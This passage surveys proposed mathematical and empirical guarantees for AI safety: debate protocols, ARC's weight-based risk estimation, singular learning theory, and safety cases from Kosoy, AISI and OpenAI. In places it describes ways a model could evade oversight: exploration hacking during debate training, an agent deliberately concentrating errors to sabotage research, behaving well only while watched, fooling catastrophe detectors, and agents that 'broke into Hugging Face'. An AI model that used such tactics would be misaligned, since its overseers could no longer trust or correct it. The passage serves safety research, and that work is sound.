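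*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk. LawZero describes the paper's argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says it covers only the danger of hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people or one-off honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are a serious problem for a guardrail, because the agent it checks may find and exploit them.

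## Guarantees about oversight and about explanations of trained networks

A guardrail that estimates the risk of an action is useful only if people can trust its estimates, which they may be unable to check. Complexity theorists study a similar problem, in which a weak judge must decide whether to believe a much more powerful machine. Their theorems underlie debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, instead tries to predict what a trained network will do by analysing its weights.

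### Debate as a theorem about oversight

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Suppose system A claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in "yes", and system B denies it. The judge can check one step but not a million. A states the calculation's intermediate result at the halfway point, and B picks the half that it says contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks.

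Complexity theorists have known since around 1990 that a judge can also check such calculations by questioning a single machine. But their method needs a mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for a step such as "decide whether this clause is fair". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The general theorem about a single machine is false for calculations that use an oracle, but a judge can still check them if two machines compete.

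The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so it left open whether a real system would have enough to argue for the truth. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem. Debater A writes out its whole argument, debater B points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

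For example, a researcher might ask for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. A carries out the review and records the reason for each step. Where a step needs judgement, A predicts how people would judge it, for instance that 75% of raters would find a serious flaw in a trial. If B disputes this prediction, human raters examine that one trial. A wins if about 75% of them find the flaw, and B wins otherwise.

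This version needs a further assumption because people's answers vary, and small errors in many predicted judgements can add up. The theorem assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows as K².

Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its passages are. If readers are certain to approve each passage, the contract always passes. If they approve each one independently with probability 99.9%, it passes only 37% of the time. Lowering each approval probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers the contract's chance of passing by 63 points, so K is at least 630. K² is then far larger than the number of passages, and debate would save the judge no work compared with reading the whole contract. This is awkward because Brown-Cohen and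 colleagues use contracts as their main example of a task that needs debate. Their theorem for judges who always give the same answer doesn't have this problem.

Even with K = 1, the protocol as published requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. A more careful analysis could surely reduce that number. The theorem guarantees only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

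The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement on any question, and that people could check the full argument themselves given enough time. It therefore doesn't cover conclusions that an AI system reached in a way no person could follow.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a great deal of work. In the recursive version of debate, A instead divides a claim into a few subclaims, B picks one to dispute, and A divides that one further. But a dishonest A can divide an easy question into very hard subclaims. B may know that the argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that this "obfuscated arguments problem" had come up in experiments with debate.

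Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the second debater's job:

1. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

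Suppose a false argument has 100 steps, with exactly one wrong step that neither debater can find. Bob gives each step a 99% probability of being correct. To beat him, Alice has to point to a probability that is clearly wrong, and on average she can't. The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

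Bob can use the same tactic against a *correct* argument of 100 steps. If each step has a 99% probability of being true, the chance that all of them are true could be anything from 0% to 99%, depending on how the errors coincide. So doubts too small for Alice to exploit can defeat her whole argument. The theorem therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. A programmer could meet this condition by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one hardly matters.

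Stability is necessary only for usefulness. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it whether it is true or false, so the protocol rejects some correct answers but does not start accepting wrong ones.

The original main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's own probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found the error and repaired the proof.

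### What an equilibrium says about a trained model

Developers would train the debaters by rewarding whichever one wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses a nearly optimal reply. Alice's strategy is part of an equilibrium if she could not do noticeably better by committing to a different one, given how Bob would reply to that one. They aim to design a game in which Alice answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium. Alice has to go first because the proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing her against herself.

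The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Gradient methods usually adjust both debaters together, so Alice may find a new trick before Bob has learned the reply. "Almost all questions" also means almost all questions from the training distribution, and the few wrong answers could be the dangerous ones. An equilibrium describes how the models play while they are being scored. In the 2023 scheme, no human takes part after training, and users trust A's answer unless B objects. A safety case based on debate would need other evidence that B still objects when it is no longer scored.

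Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth. They ask whether a judge could manage with only one system. An earlier impossibility theorem shows that no method works for every calculation that consults an oracle, because the judge must check every human answer if the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers is wrong.

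A cheating system then has to falsify more than that fraction. If ε is 1%, a judge who checks 500 answers at random has less than a 0.7% chance of missing every false one. The system could still cheat by giving true answers to the wrong questions, so it also has to prove that it asked the right ones. For this case, their protocol with the fewest human judgements needs on the order of 1/ε of them, but it protects only against cheating systems with limited computing power.

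Robustness and stability both exclude arguments that fail if a single judgement is wrong, such as the contract in which every passage matters. These theorems also take human judgement as the standard of correctness, so if raters share a mistaken belief, an honest debater wins by predicting the mistake.

### Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know how a network would behave on untested inputs, including those too rare to turn up in tests. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan. Developers would monitor training and record the structure that the network acquires. An algorithm would use this record to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and the developers would then train the network to lower that estimate.

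Today developers estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the expected squared error is a ten-thousandth of the output's variance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that an algorithm that analyses the weights can always do at least as well in about the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle and states it fairly precisely in *Competing with sampling*. For every type of network there should be an estimation algorithm, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation, at most about as long as the weights, that lets the algorithm match sampling. People need not understand the explanation.

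An explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, so the algorithm has to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. It must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate an average output of 1. A mechanistic algorithm whose analysis otherwise suggests an average of 0 would use the observed outputs for those 100 inputs but keep its estimate for all the others at 0 until it had a structural reason to change it.

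ARC illustrates the possible gain with a rare output. Suppose a program flags a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10^(−18), and random testing would take about 10^18 tries to find one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes a few million tries in total.

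The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. If the second and third always occur together, the true probability is 10^(−12), a million times higher than the estimate. If all three do, it is 10^(−6). The three separate probabilities alone prove only that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million. The estimate is far more informative than this bound, but it could be too low by a factor of a trillion.

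### Why ARC does not ask for proof

Mathematicians often make good estimates that they can't prove. One example in Winer's overview is the fraction of numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. (For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) The natural guess is half, treating the numbers as independent coin tosses. If they do behave that way, the guess is typically off by about 0.0015 percentage points, while an estimate from a random sample of 10,000 numbers would be off by about half a point. Nobody has proved the independence, although it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is also unproved. ARC claims that if such a guess is wrong, there is a reason, and that an algorithm can correct its estimate once someone supplies that reason. It doesn't claim that anyone will ever prove the independence.

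A network with billions of weights is much messier than the prime numbers, so requiring proof could leave developers with no useful number. Even checking that an explanation is true may take too much computation. ARC considered a version of the principle with verifiable explanations and found that the algorithm could take up to n times as long, where n is the number of weights in the network. With a billion weights, a one-second estimate could take up to about 32 years. ARC therefore lets the algorithm trust an explanation produced during training.

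Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals no more than running it. If training hid a harmful plan in the weights this well, no analysis of the finished network would find it. But an algorithm that followed the training could record the plan as the network acquired it. ARC hopes this would take no more computing than the training itself.

Without a proof, nobody knows when to distrust an estimate. One that wrongly treats two conditions as independent looks the same as one that does so correctly. The principle addresses this by requiring estimates to be accurate on average over random questions. But whether a network will cause a catastrophe is not a random question, and training may have shaped the weights in ways that affect the answer.

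### The latest results

ARC's best results concern multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU unit's sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the unit's output over ten thousand random inputs would estimate the same value with a typical error of 0.006.

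*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to a whole network. Its algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the means and correlations of the outputs, layer by layer. Since the outputs are not exactly normal, it also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from the normal shape. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error falls as 1/n^K, where n is the number of units in each layer.

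Wu and colleagues prove that for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, their best version is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, provided n is large and the required error is small. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but ReLU networks behaved as predicted in the experiments.

With 256 units per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, it often does worse than sampling because ARC has not optimized the code.

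The advantage was larger for rare outputs. In one test, the algorithm used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling for some problems outside neural networks, such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles.

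The perceptron theorem is proven, but it bounds the average error over networks with random weights, not the error for any particular network, and training makes the weights far from random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, some of which have only a few hundred weights.

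He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Even a perfect estimate would need a definition of catastrophe. ARC imagines building a detector from other AI systems, but a more capable network might fool it. ARC hopes to flag outputs that look good for unusual reasons, but Winer says nobody has yet stated this as a well-defined conjecture. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter objected that nothing inside a network determines which behaviour serves people's purposes.

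### Singular learning theory

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s, describes which of these settings Bayesian learning favors. Classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different predictions, but this is not true of neural networks. For example, if a unit's output weight is zero, changing its input weights has no effect on the network's predictions.

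Watanabe's theory assigns each solution a learning coefficient, λ. The volume of nearby settings that are almost as accurate shrinks as δ^λ, where δ is the loss in accuracy that one is willing to accept. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a neural network it can be much smaller, which means that far more settings are nearly as good. With n independent examples, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

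n × average loss + λ × log n.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a complex one has λ = 100, but the complex one's average loss is lower by 0.01. The learner favors the simple solution until it has been trained on about 104,000 examples, then switches to the complex one. Watanabe also proved that if the model can represent the true distribution, the expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/n for large n.

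These theorems concern a learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, whereas developers use gradient descent, which follows a single path. The evidence linking the two comes from small networks. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) found that training a toy network often moved it from simpler, less accurate solutions to more complex and accurate ones, much as the Bayesian theory would suggest. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ while training small language models and found that changes in λ marked stages in which the models acquired new abilities.

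The experiments make the theory a promising way to detect when a network changes how it works, but they don't show that gradient descent generally finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favor. A low λ also doesn't mean that a solution is safe, because a Bayesian learner favors "behave well while someone is watching" over "behave well" if it fits the training data equally well and has a lower λ.

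### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Object described | Statement proved or sought | What it ranges over | Key assumptions | What it would certify | Strongest result to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret bound | Learning agent | Regret grows more slowly than time | Every environment in a class | No traps; true environment in the class | Nearly as much utility as an informed policy | Order √T for slot machines, the best possible rate |
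| Regret bound with an advisor | Learning agent | Small regret despite traps | Each of N hypotheses | Advisor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Good performance with little risk of ruin | Order (1 − γ)^(1/4), for finite classes |
| Asking for help in unfamiliar situations | Learning agent | Vanishing added risk, or slowly growing loss of reward | Every environment that fits the assumptions | Advice carries over between similar situations | Little more harm than the advisor would do | Loss and requests both grow more slowly than time |
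| Pessimism | Ideal Bayesian agent | Unprecedented events are unlikely | Environments a program could simulate | Truth has prior weight; enough pessimism | Caution about new actions | Limit on probability, but no timescale |
| Regret in partly described worlds | Learning agent | Regret against the guaranteed value grows slowly | Every environment that fits a true hypothesis | At least one hypothesis is true | A minimum level of performance | Order √T, in feasible time for one bandit problem |
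| Quantilizing | Rule for choosing actions | Expected cost at most 1/q times the baseline's | Every cost that is never negative | Safe baseline | Limited extra harm | Complete proof; best rule of its kind |
| Hippocratic principle | AI assistant | Almost no expected harm relative to the user alone | Average over hypotheses, without offsetting gains | Reliable information about the user | Help that doesn't backfire, by the user's beliefs | Sketch of a protocol |
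| Corrigibility | Idealized assistant | Deferring is the best policy | Beliefs and kinds of human error | Rational human, or correctly weighted rewards for deference | Acceptance of shutdown | Limit on failures when the largest model error is small |
| Generalization bound | Trained network | Limited average error | New examples from the same distribution | Independent examples; short description of what training changed | Average accuracy | Informative bounds for models with billions of parameters |
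| Effective horizon | Training algorithm | Limited number of steps to an optimal policy | Environments with a given horizon | Random play reveals good actions | Fast learning, not safety | Correlation of 0.81 with one algorithm's results |
| Verified specification | System and world model | The system meets its specification | Everything the model allows | Accurate model; right specification | No specified harm, or a limited chance of it | Verified software that withstood expert attacks |
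| Bayesian harm bound | Guardrail | The true risk stays below the stated limit | Every action at every time | True theory on the list, with enough prior weight | Blocking of risky actions | Proof for exact calculation |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Oversight protocol | The honest debater wins | Every opponent | A person could check the full argument | Correct answers from well-trained debaters | Number of judgements independent of length |
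| Prover-estimator debate | Oversight protocol | An honest estimator wins on average | Questions from a distribution | Stable arguments, for usefulness | Mostly correct answers at equilibrium | Proof, after a correction |
| Single-prover oversight | Oversight protocol | The judge probably rejects false claims | Cheating systems, in some cases only efficient ones | Result survives a few wrong judgements | Correct answers from one system | Order 1/ε human judgements |
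| Matching sampling | Network's weights | An estimate at least as good as sampling | Average over random questions | A short explanation exists | Probability of rare failures | Success for random networks, not trained ones |
| Singular learning theory | Bayesian learner | Preference among solutions; expected loss | Large amounts of data | Independent examples | Which solutions learning favours | Exact limits; experiments on small networks |

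Most of the theorems about learners cover whatever the learner comes to believe or do, in every environment of the class. Kosoy wants this kind of coverage for AI agents that might change their behaviour once they run the economy. But nobody has proved an informative bound of this kind for a network that companies train. A generalization bound does apply to such a network, but it stops applying as soon as the weights or the distribution of inputs changes. ARC's programme also starts from the network's weights, and it aims to cover failures that have never appeared in a test. No other approach in the table would combine these two advantages, which helps explain why Christiano considers a 10% chance worth pursuing.

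An estimate and a proof are useful for different decisions. In the example of the three conditions, a developer who can tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe can rely on the proof. If the limit is one in a billion, only the estimate can support the decision. It would still do so if two of the conditions always coincided, but not if all three did. A developer with this stricter limit would therefore do better to look for a cause that could trigger all three conditions at once than to run more random tests.

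Some of the theorems give rates and others only limits. Kosoy's bound for agents with an advisor has an explicit rate, so anyone can calculate when it stops being vacuous. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee that their agent will match its advisor holds only in the limit, as do Watanabe's theorems and the claim that deep reinforcement learning has vanishing regret for some natural prior. Wu and colleagues prove a rate, but it holds only for sufficiently wide networks, and only experiments can show how wide they must be.

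## How theorems and experiments combine in a case for safety

To rely on any of these guarantees, developers have to show that their particular system meets the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a theorem limits the probability of a disaster to one in a million if its assumptions are true, and the developers are 95% sure that they are. Then

probability of disaster ≤ 1/1,000,000 + 5%.

The first term covers the case in which the assumptions are true. If one of them is false, the theorem guarantees nothing, so the second term sets the probability of disaster to 1 in that case. The total is about 5%. A theorem with a bound of one in a billion would hardly change the total, but evidence that made the developers 99% sure of the assumptions would reduce it to about 1%. If a theorem has ten assumptions and the developers are 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as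 10%.

The 5% is doubt about a single fact that is the same for every copy of the system, so it does not mean that about 50 out of 1,000 copies will fail. Most likely none will, but there is a 5% chance that the theorem protects none of them.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this reasoning to any estimate of a very small risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

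This calculation assumes that a flaw in the argument is usually harmless. That may be reasonable for a physics experiment, where nothing is searching for the flaw. But an AI that compares many plans may choose one for which an assumption fails, as the maximizer with 10,000 plans did. Unless developers have a separate reason to expect a harmless outcome, they should use the more pessimistic sum.

Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine the safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error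 in each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, over a million times the estimated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to consider the question would find that the Earth had survived, however large the risk was. The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, but nobody could have known that in advance.

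An error can be in the calculations, in the model of the particular situation, or in the general theory behind the model. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In an alignment theorem, the proof is the calculation, and having a computer check it in Lean removes only errors of that kind. The model, which includes the learner's hypotheses and the assumptions about its advisor, could still be wrong. So could the theory, which includes the general picture of an agent that affects the world only through its chosen actions. That picture leaves out unintended channels such as radio signals.

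A second argument can help if it does not depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 4% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 4%, even if the arguments look very different.

### How people can check an assumption

The table sorts assumptions by the kind of evidence that could support them.

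| How to check it | Example of an assumption | What can remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The program never takes an action outside its permitted list | Whether the computer runs the program as written |
| Test | A judge model is wrong about at most 5% of responses | Whether later responses resemble the tested ones |
| Measuring people | Users answer a cleaning robot's questions truthfully | Whether they still would in unfamiliar situations |
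| Physics | The hardware leaks almost no information | Effects that nobody thought of |
| Impossible before deployment | AI agents still accept correction once they run the economy | Almost everything |

Kosoy's theorem about agents with an advisor needs several of these checks. It assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, which no number of observations can establish. Mathematicians can help by weakening this to an assumption that researchers can test, such as that the advisor's own behaviour leads to irreversible harm at a low rate. In 2018 Kosoy listed such a version of the theorem as a future improvement.

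But they would need a lot of data. Like the model with no errors in 10,000 examples, an advisor with no disasters in 10,000 decisions could still have a failure rate of about 0.03%. If the agent then delegates 1,000 times, the chance of at least one disaster could be 26%. Showing that this chance is below 1% would take a record of about 300,000 decisions without a disaster.

The theorem also requires the advisor to take an optimal action with probability greater than ε. Researchers could measure ε by studying people on tasks with known best answers, such as chess endgames or simulated machines. A mistake about ε is less serious than a mistake about traps, because if researchers think ε is 0.1 and it is really 0.01, the part of the regret bound that covers delegation becomes at most ten times as large.

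Two further assumptions depend partly on physics. An action must have the same effect whether the agent or the advisor carries it out. Kosoy noted that this cannot be exactly true, if only because advisors remember what they did. The advisor must also be ready to take over at any moment, which is impossible for a person if the agent makes a thousand decisions a second. The agent could hand over control for whole intervals instead, but if the theorem simply treats the advisor's whole behavior during an interval as one action, the bound gets exponentially worse.

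The remaining assumption is that the advisor is safe in situations that the agent's own plans create, such as a half-built reactor. The 300,000 ordinary decisions are weak evidence about this, and developers cannot observe the advisor in a situation that does not exist yet. They could test the advisor in a simulator, or stop the agent from entering situations unlike those in which they tested the advisor. The second option replaces an untestable assumption with a rule that a program can enforce, but it would make the agent less useful.

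### What Kosoy wants from experiments

In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy expected any final risk estimate to include numbers that nobody could derive from first principles, because they depend on people and the physical universe. She suggested estimating them from the evolution of intelligence, human brains, physics, and experiments with weak AI systems and the people who interact with them. A design would have to be highly reliable across cautious margins of error for these numbers. If experiments put ε between 0.02 and 0.2, for example, the design would have to be safe at 0.02.

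She also accepted shortcuts without a proof, as long as their failure would make the AI less capable but not misaligned. She wanted as much testing as possible as a last protection against errors in the analysis.

Her conditions became more specific in 2026. A critic was worried that Kosoy and a collaborator might decide by themselves that they had specified alignment properly, and then build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They would base it on computational superimitation, Kosoy's proposed protocol for learning a user's values. The critic said that very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them. Kosoy answered for herself and her research group, CORAL, that she does hope to build such a system, or one based on a later version of the protocol, but only when four conditions hold:

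1. The theory is much more developed.
2. Theorists have reduced its assumptions to a simple and intuitive core, worked out what they imply, and connected them to fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
3. Researchers have built scaled-down models and studied them with interpretability tools that also come out of the theory.
4. Nobody can wait for stronger validation, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

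She said that CORAL welcomes thoughtful criticism and will support a global moratorium that would also apply to CORAL. Without a moratorium, the group does not promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she thinks will never come.

The links to other sciences would let people in those fields notice a false assumption without knowing the rest of the theory. The plan for scaled-down models is weaker, because if the theory leaves out some way that networks acquire goals, tools derived from it may fail to detect it, and the experiments would not be an independent check. Researchers could partly correct for this by testing the tools on deliberately misaligned models, as Anthropic proposes for its audits, and by using other tools as well.

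The fourth condition is about whether a system is safer than the alternative, rather than whether it is safe. Suppose CORAL's system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and rival systems would otherwise cause one with a probability of 60%. If CORAL's system was certain to stop the rivals as long as it didn't cause a catastrophe itself, building it would reduce the total risk to 20%. If it had only a 10% chance of stopping them in that case, the total risk would be 20% + 80% × 90% × 60%, or about 63%, which is worse than the 60% risk without it. CORAL would therefore also need evidence that its system could stop the rivals. Someone who has worked on a theory for years may not be the best judge of these probabilities. Ord and colleagues recommend a separate "red team" that tries to demonstrate a risk, followed by repeated rounds of mutual criticism.

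### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out where theorems could support such an argument. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They describe their sketch as the first whose central evidence is theory about training rather than evaluation results.

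The system is an AI researcher inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages research. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the centre is then reset. Developers train the system by debate, and they continue this training while it is in use. The safety case depends on four claims.

| Claim | Role of theory | Role of tests and measurement | Main gap |
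|---|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | Proof that efficient debaters can play at equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement | Evidence that the debaters tried every well-rewarded strategy |
| At equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | Proof that a debate approximates an exhaustive one | Trial debates that compare human judgements with known answers | Evidence that small errors don't change the conclusions |
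| The error rate stays low in use | Regret bound for continued training | Checks that retraining is frequent and works properly | Protection where a single error could be disastrous |
| The system cannot do unacceptable harm at that error rate | Calculation of the likely number of bad actions | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage over long periods |

The proofs cover the debate game but not training, where the largest gap lies. A debater might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a good strategy so that training never reinforces it. One proposed test is to freeze the first debater and train the second one further against it. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not hiding anything. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and that their view of exploration hacking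 as the main danger at this point is mostly a hunch.

A regret bound connects the error rate to the harm. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ the share of errors that remain after training. Over T decisions, the total loss is at most of order

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T.

If k = 100, ε′ = 1% and the unstated constants are 1, the first term is ten times as large as the second after a million decisions. The terms are equal after 100 million decisions, after which the remaining errors matter more. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term.

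A low average error rate may also be too weak to support the fourth claim. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run would be below one in a million. But Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, as if the agent had chosen it. An agent that chose its errors could behave perfectly in two runs out of three, take 30 bad actions in the third, and still average 1%. Developers would therefore need a limit on the errors in each run.

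Theory can also be wrong. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem later needed a correction. A developer who had cited the original version would have relied on a false statement.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They see it mainly as a way to identify missing evidence, and suggest combining it with tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internals. The argument covers only uses in which serious harm would take many errors, so an agent that could do something irreversible in a single mistake would need a different argument.

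### What AISI wants from learning theorists

Many of these gaps are also research questions in AISI's Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether theory can detect that training has stopped at a merely local optimum, how to keep the error rate low during deployment, and whether developers can limit what a system can do in the few cases where it is wrong. Such limits could make the fourth claim easier to defend without making the system more accurate.

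The agenda cites Kosoy's work when it calls for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware companies use. The goal is a prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows optimal planning in time that grows only polynomially with the length of a hypothesis's description. This requirement is stronger than Kosoy's weak feasibility, which lets computing time grow exponentially with that length.

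Another question is whether an overseer can decline to judge unsafe cases and still have bounded regret. Kosoy's agents do something similar when they delegate, and her theorem limits how often they do so. Without such a limit, an overseer could avoid all mistakes by judging nothing. AISI also asks for an upper bound on how fast a model forgets safety constraints during further training. That would address a weakness of generalization bounds, which no longer apply once the weights change.

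AISI treats theorems as parts of a larger argument, and most of the theorems it asks for do not exist yet. Kosoy's programme and the Alignment Project differ more in the systems they start from than in the theorems they want. AISI starts from debate and the networks companies already train, and asks what would have to be true of them for the argument to hold.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

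After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require safety cases of its own. Its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. The post calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

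The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, attack their own isolated test environments to find weaknesses, and keep records that agents cannot alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

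OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can prevent harm if another fails. These measures rely on tests, barriers and people rather than on a theorem about what the model will do, so developers can use them on current models.

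Like separate arguments for safety, these layers are less valuable if they fail together, and a capable agent could look for actions that get past all of them. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape, which is a good way to find shared weaknesses. However, a failure to escape is good evidence that the layers work only if the models really tried.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a more general criticism. It compares alignment safety cases with those in established safety-critical industries, and finds that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a finished system at deployment and have paid too little attention to reducing hazards throughout a system's life. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by starting during training, but The Indian Express reports that they do not cover deployment. For a case that includes a theorem, the criticism implies that someone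 has to keep checking the assumptions, because an advisor can get tired and a judge model that was once accurate may later face different attacks.

### Reliability in new conditions

In a 2026 discussion about the lessons of high-reliability engineering, participants considered how much developers can achieve by testing narrow parts. One proposed making individual components extremely reliable, for instance ensuring that a language model resists certain kinds of hacks 99.99% of the time in a single pass. This could be a large part of the solution, though it would not solve every problem, just as good vehicle engineering does not prevent every traffic problem.

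The original post's author replied by comparing this to testing a car at under 10 km/h on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A car that is 99.99% reliable on the track might be 10% reliable in the rain, or not reliable at all. Companies have a huge incentive to build AI that can run innovative businesses alone for years, in a world that may differ greatly from today's, and nobody can safely test it in those conditions. He thought developers would need to understand such systems deeply enough to extrapolate from tests to those conditions.

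The first view is reasonable for components that will keep doing the same task, although a system that is 99.99% reliable on each pass still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 passes. The second view identifies the harder problem, but understanding a system does not remove the need for experiments. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so an engineer can predict that a car that stops in 0.6 metres at 10 km/h will need about 60 metres at 100 km/h. If a slow test on a wet surface shows that water halves the tyres' grip, the prediction for rain is 120 metres. The engineer can make this prediction without driving fast, but it fails if the tyres start to float on the water, because the formula assumes that they touch the road.
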